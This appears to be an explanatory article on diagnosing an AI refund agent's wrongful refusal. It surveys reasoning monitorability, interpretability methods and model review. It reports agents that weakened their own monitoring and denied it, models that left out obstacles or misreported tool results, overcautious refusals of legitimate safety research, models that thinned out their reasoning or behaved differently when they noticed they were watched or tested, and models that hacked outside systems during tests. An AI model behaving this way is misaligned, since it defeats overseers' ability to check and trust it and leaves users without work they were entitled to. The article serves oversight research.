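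Models have also become better at changing their reasoning text on request. In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published a test of this with more than 13,000 tasks, such as avoiding certain words while reasoning. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models followed such instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. OpenAI called this good news because models that can't control their reasoning text probably can't use it to hide anything. About six months later, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI reported that the rate had climbed from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol and then to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra. These later figures cover only reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, so they can't be compared exactly with the March ones.

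AISI's tests had similar results, though models still have difficulty keeping certain content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only by explicitly instructing models to do it, and has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. However, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon controls its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for the length of the text.

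OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes produced much less reasoning when told that its reasoning was monitored. Some runs at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no reasoning text. Telling an agent in its system prompt that staff review its reasoning may therefore leave them with less reasoning to review.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes add to this. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can give it more control over its reasoning text, as can training on text that other models wrote. In March OpenAI had reported that control fell with further training, so the effect seems to depend on the training. draganover's *Hillclimbing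 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning. If so, ordinary progress in text prediction will make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

OpenAI calls both abilities "imperfect proxies" for how well people can monitor a model. A model that can change its reasoning text may never do so unprompted. The Russian business magazine Инк points out that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning text were no more successful at evading a monitor.

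Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less revealing, and all three became easier to monitor. It also made models that had not been altered this way easier to monitor. However, only the provider can train a rented model like this.

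A simpler option for the shop is to use a fairly small model with a long chain of thought. Инк mentions earlier OpenAI work in which such a model sometimes matched a stronger one with a short chain of thought. The small model uses more computing time, but its reasoning is easier to follow. That may be a good trade for a refund agent with 2,000 requests a month, provided that the shop can see the reasoning.

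A model can decide without writing out its reasons, so the shop can't conclude that the earlier refunds played no part just because the reasoning never mentions them. If the reasoning quotes the Austrian deadline, though, the deadline did reach the model, and the shop can test whether it affected the decision.

### Treating the agent's account as a lead

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* covers two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026. In both, an agent read routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of its work, and one agent later denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet, and CNA reported that the company was still unsure whether the models were overzealous or tended to evade monitoring.

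OpenAI trained these models and could read what they wrote while they worked. It still couldn't explain the behaviour, so a shop is unlikely to find the cause of a refusal by questioning its agent. OpenAI could at least establish that the denial was false. An operator that believed the agent, like someone who believed Grok's denial that anyone had altered its prompt, would have stopped investigating.

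Incomplete reports are probably more common than false ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A refund agent might likewise write "return assessed and refused" without mentioning that one of the photos failed to load.

The agent's account is still useful because it helps the shop choose which prompt lines to test first. Testing all 40 lines would produce about two false alarms on average, whereas testing three lines picked from the agent's account would produce about 0.15. Here is how the shop might check three claims the agent could make about the coffee machine.

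| The agent's claim | What to look for in the trace | What to change in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| The photos showed damage | Whether both photos reached the model | Use photos of a spotless machine |
| The return was too late | The delivery date and the deadline that the model received | Make the delivery date one day before the request |
| The customer had already had two refunds | Whether the database result came before the refusal | Remove the earlier refunds from the recorded result |

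The trace can refute a claim within minutes, for example if neither photo ever reached the model. Replays then test any claim the trace doesn't refute. If the agent still refuses in about 34 of 50 replays with photos of a spotless machine, damage didn't drive the refusals, however sure the agent sounded.

The agent didn't mention the Austrian help page in any of these three claims, though the shop's replays showed that the page was one of the causes. An engineer who tested only what the agent had mentioned would have missed it. The shop can use the agent's account to find possible causes, but shouldn't use it to rule any out.

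The wording of the question also matters, because models tend to agree with the person asking. A leading question such as "Was it because of the earlier refunds?" encourages a yes, so an open question is better. It's worth asking it in ten separate copies of the conversation, because explanations vary between runs, as decisions do. If the ten copies give six different reasons, the shop has learned very little about why the agent refused. Ten identical answers would still need checking, because a model can repeat the same plausible mistake every time.

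The same caution applies to the staff who approve refusals before they go out. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of how AI companies review code that agents write. The agent submits the code with an account of what it did and why, and reviewers tend to accept the stated intent, which makes their review less independent. The shop could show its staff the photos and the order, ask for a decision, and only then reveal the agent's reasons.

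Having a second model review the agent's work instead of staff doesn't remove the problem. Exame reports a simulation in which AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. Both models came from the same family, so they may miss the same things. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems that it had missed in the actions alone. An operator that uses a model as a reviewer could test it with and without the reasoning on cases with known answers, and keep whichever version misses fewer violations.

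The reply to the customer shouldn't include the agent's account until someone has checked it. If the shop writes that the water tank was damaged, and the customer has photos of an intact one, the shop will have a second wrong statement to answer for. The shop can truthfully say that the refusal was a mistake, that the refund is on its way, and that it is still looking into the cause.

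## What looking inside the model can add

The shop has paid the customer but still doesn't know why the agent refused. Examining what the model computed from the photos, the earlier refunds and the Austrian page before it wrote the refusal would be a more direct way to find out than using replays or the agent's own account.

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next word. Those numbers contain whatever the model has computed about the conversation by that point. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record them, but understanding them is harder.

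### Four methods

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out | What the shop could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | One input and one output | A score for each part of the input | Which lines and search results pushed the model towards refusing |
| Probe | Activations, plus labelled examples for training | The probability that a concept is present | Whether the model registered this customer as a likely cheat |
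| Circuit tracing | The activations behind one output | A diagram of internal concepts and their influence on each other | Whether "damaged" came from the photos or from somewhere else |
| Readable descriptions | The activation at one point in the text | A paragraph in plain language, or the answer to a question | What the model had registered but did not write down |

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. SHAP and LIME can do this from outside the model, by changing the input and recording how the output changes. A program with access to the internals can instead calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output's probability would change if one of the numbers representing the input changed slightly. It then multiplies the gradient by the difference between that number and a neutral value. One calculation scores every word in the prompt, whereas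 the shop needs 50 replays to test a single line. But the scores are estimates, and separate scores can't describe causes that work together, as the prompt line and the Austrian page did. A long prompt also produces thousands of scores, which Chaduvula and colleagues say are often hard to interpret.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To test whether the refund agent's model represents customers as suspicious, a researcher could collect 500 conversations that people have labelled suspicious or innocent, record the model's activations for each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe would then give the probability that Tuesday's conversation belongs in the suspicious group. A high probability would show that the activations contained this information, but not that it affected the model's decision. The researcher also has to think of the right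 concept before training the probe.

Circuit tracing works without a predefined list of concepts. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They interpret each entry, called a feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most. An attribution graph then links the active features by their estimated influence on each other and on the output.

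OpenAI's dictionaries typically have two million entries, far too many to test one by one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate each feature's effect on a given reply with a formula:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many texts, d is the direction in the activations that corresponds to the feature, and g is the gradient of the loss, which rises as the reply becomes less likely. Suppose g · d is −0.5, so more of the feature makes a refusal more likely, and the feature is 2 units above its average. Then δ is 1, and returning the feature to its average would make the refusal about 2.7 times less likely.

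They calculate δ for two replies to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and subtract to help explain why the model gave one reply rather than the other. They then check the highest-scoring features by steering, or strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. One model sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Using 148 pairs of its replies, they identified a feature for provocative, over-the-top language, and strengthening that feature increased the unwanted replies by 40%. The same feature scored highest for another model that researchers had trained to give wrong health advice. Neither experiment traced a behaviour that customers had complained about.

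The newest methods produce text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain questions about a model's activations, and these models matched or exceeded other methods on auditing tests. This kind of training needs examples where researchers already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that need by training two models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description that leaves out something important produces a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions. After training, the rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

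The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were also more reliable when they recurred over several neighbouring words. If a description of the coffee machine run put the return six days past the deadline, the shop should doubt it. Repeated references to a dishonest customer would be a good reason to replay the run.

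### Three investigations of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used several of these methods on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in early 2026. In one case, as in the shop's, the model refused a valid request and gave a strange reason.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused some of its requests for help with safety research. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a test with similar, legitimate requests. The older models refused about 60% of them, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. In one request, a user wanted a program that would make test prompts look like ordinary use, so that a model couldn't tell it was being tested. Opus 4.6 objected that this would undermine safety evaluations, although the purpose was to improve them.

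Anthropic worried that this was a false excuse. Its researchers found that features for harmful requests and deception were active on the user's text, before the model had written anything. They found no further active features for concealment or false excuses where the model gave its odd reason. Text descriptions of the activations also suggested that the model had classed the request as harmful. Anthropic concluded that the model had misjudged the request and was not hiding another motive. The evidence for the misjudgment is stronger than the evidence against a hidden motive, because a dictionary of features can have gaps, and a missing feature would look the same as an inactive one.

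Opus 4.6 also sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. A refund agent that did this might report the delivery date it expected instead of the one in the database.

Some of the active features related to deception, so the researchers checked whether the model had meant to mislead. An attribution graph indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this result influenced its answer more than the tool's result did. The deception features became active only after the false report. Descriptions of the activations showed the same order of events. Anthropic thinks the model didn't plan to deceive but afterwards registered its report as misleading. Both methods rely on the same model's activations, so they could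 share an error, and the graph estimates influence without testing it. A trace would have shown the mismatch between 492 and 491, but not whether it came from a plan or a habit.

The best-supported finding concerns early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to people who had written only in English. One of these users had mentioned vodka, but the tool's descriptions referred to Russian several words before that, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which the question had been translated into English but the reply had not. They searched the training data and found such examples, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the tool.

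Providers can also trace causes without looking at activations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that the "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It compared training outputs with and without these words and found that the reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with them higher in 76.2% of datasets. The habit then spread to replies without that setting. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI also added an instruction to its coding agent's prompt. The investigation used traffic records, reward scores and training data, most of which an operator never sees.

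### Why most operators can't use these methods

An operator that rents a model receives its replies but not its activations. Even with access to the activations, an operator would need substantial resources, because researchers have to build the tools for each model. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs a full copy of the model to write the descriptions and about two thirds of another to rebuild the activations. Few operators have their own specialists, though large companies that do may manage something similar. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interview two quantitative analysts at Barclays about the bank's method for monitoring AI through its internals.

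The methods also explain one output at a time, while an agent's run may contain hundreds. In the airline tests by Chaduvula and colleagues, failures often built up gradually. The early steps looked reasonable, but the agent's information about the booking became less accurate until a late tool call could no longer succeed. A perfect explanation of that call would show only that the model acted sensibly on wrong information. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of current techniques in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*.

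The cause of an agent's behavior is often outside the model. If the harness dropped one of the customer's photos, the activations would reflect a conversation with one photo, but it would be much easier to see this in the trace. None of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints was to the model, so examining its internals would have been an indirect way to find the cause.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove the first obstacle. The shop could record activations, train probes and steer the model, and no provider could replace the version it had tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their training code and finished tools for several popular open models. In one of their tests, AI agents with such a tool were better than those without it at finding why a deliberately corrupted model misbehaved. The agents with the tool could succeed even without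 access to the model's training data.

The free tools have limits, though. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from the published oracles for Qwen3, an open model, are too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention fraud doesn't prove that the model didn't suspect it. An operator also can't explain a rented model by examining an open one, because the two may refuse the same request for different reasons.

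### Agentic interpretability

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should help people understand it, as a good teacher would. The method needs no access to activations. Over several turns, the model works out what the person knows and has misunderstood, and adapts its explanations. The person in turn gets better at predicting the model. "Agentic" refers to the model's active part in the explanation, and the method applies to any language model that can hold a conversation.

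The head of customer service might say that she has never read the refund agent's prompt. The model would explain the line about repeat refunds and suggest that she try the same request from a customer with no earlier refunds. That goes further than asking why the agent refused, because she also gets a test she can run.

Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that this approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They consider "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals, a better fit for high-stakes safety work. The conversational approach is also hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of the method and two people will have different conversations. Kim and colleagues answer the objection that a conversation leaves nothing for others to check by saying that the model can write a summary at the end.

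In 2025, Kim and colleagues thought there was still time to learn from models while most were cooperative. The agent that falsely denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring makes that assumption look less safe. The shop could still use the method to train its agent's owner. Kim and colleagues also propose a more ambitious version for researchers, who would question a model while altering its internals and compare its explanations with the effects of each change. This would make it harder for a deceptive model to keep its explanations consistent.

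### Auditable actions or model internals

People who work in AI governance, such as Elsayed and Jones, tend to prioritise records, because an organisation can settle a complaint and show that an agent stayed within its limits without knowing anything about the model's activations. Zhu and colleagues also want accountability for the whole system, but they would build interpretability into each stage of an agent's work, from setting goals to judging results.

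Interpretability researchers answer that a record of good behaviour doesn't show what produced it. Suppose the shop's agent refuses every late return in a test and cites the deadline each time. It might be applying the deadline, or it might be reacting to customers' irritation, which is more common among people returning things late. The traces would look the same, but in the second case the agent would also refuse an irritated customer whose return was on time.

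The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of a constructed scenario in its activations. Such signs were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when researchers made the tests more realistic. If the refund agent also detects that the shop is testing it, a score of 294 out of 300 could overstate how well it follows the rule with customers.

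Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 attempts by models to hack outsiders during British safety tests. The testers could list the actions, but weren't sure when the agent had understood that they were real. In other cases that Anthropic investigated, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The misconfiguration explains how the model reached outside systems, but not whether it thought they were part of the simulation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking", and cites them as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now works more on present-day safety problems.

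Researchers disagree about how complete an internal explanation can be. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports on Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who re-examined GPT-2 XL, an old model with 307,200 neurons (its basic computing units). In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of them, but with AI tools he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this can guarantee a full picture, since a neuron with a harmless meaning could do something else in combination with others. His team had already stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to specific safety problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. If Nanda is right, looking inside a model can reveal an unexpected reason for its behaviour but can't rule out others.

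Replays can settle part of the disagreement without looking inside the model. The shop could run 50 late requests from polite customers and 50 punctual ones from irritated customers for about ten euros. But someone must first suspect that irritation affects the agent's decisions. Looking inside the model is most useful when nobody can list the possible wrong reasons in advance, as with an agent that sorts hospital patients by urgency. An operator in that position could ask its provider to investigate the model's internals, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, or run an open-weight model and hire people who can examine it.
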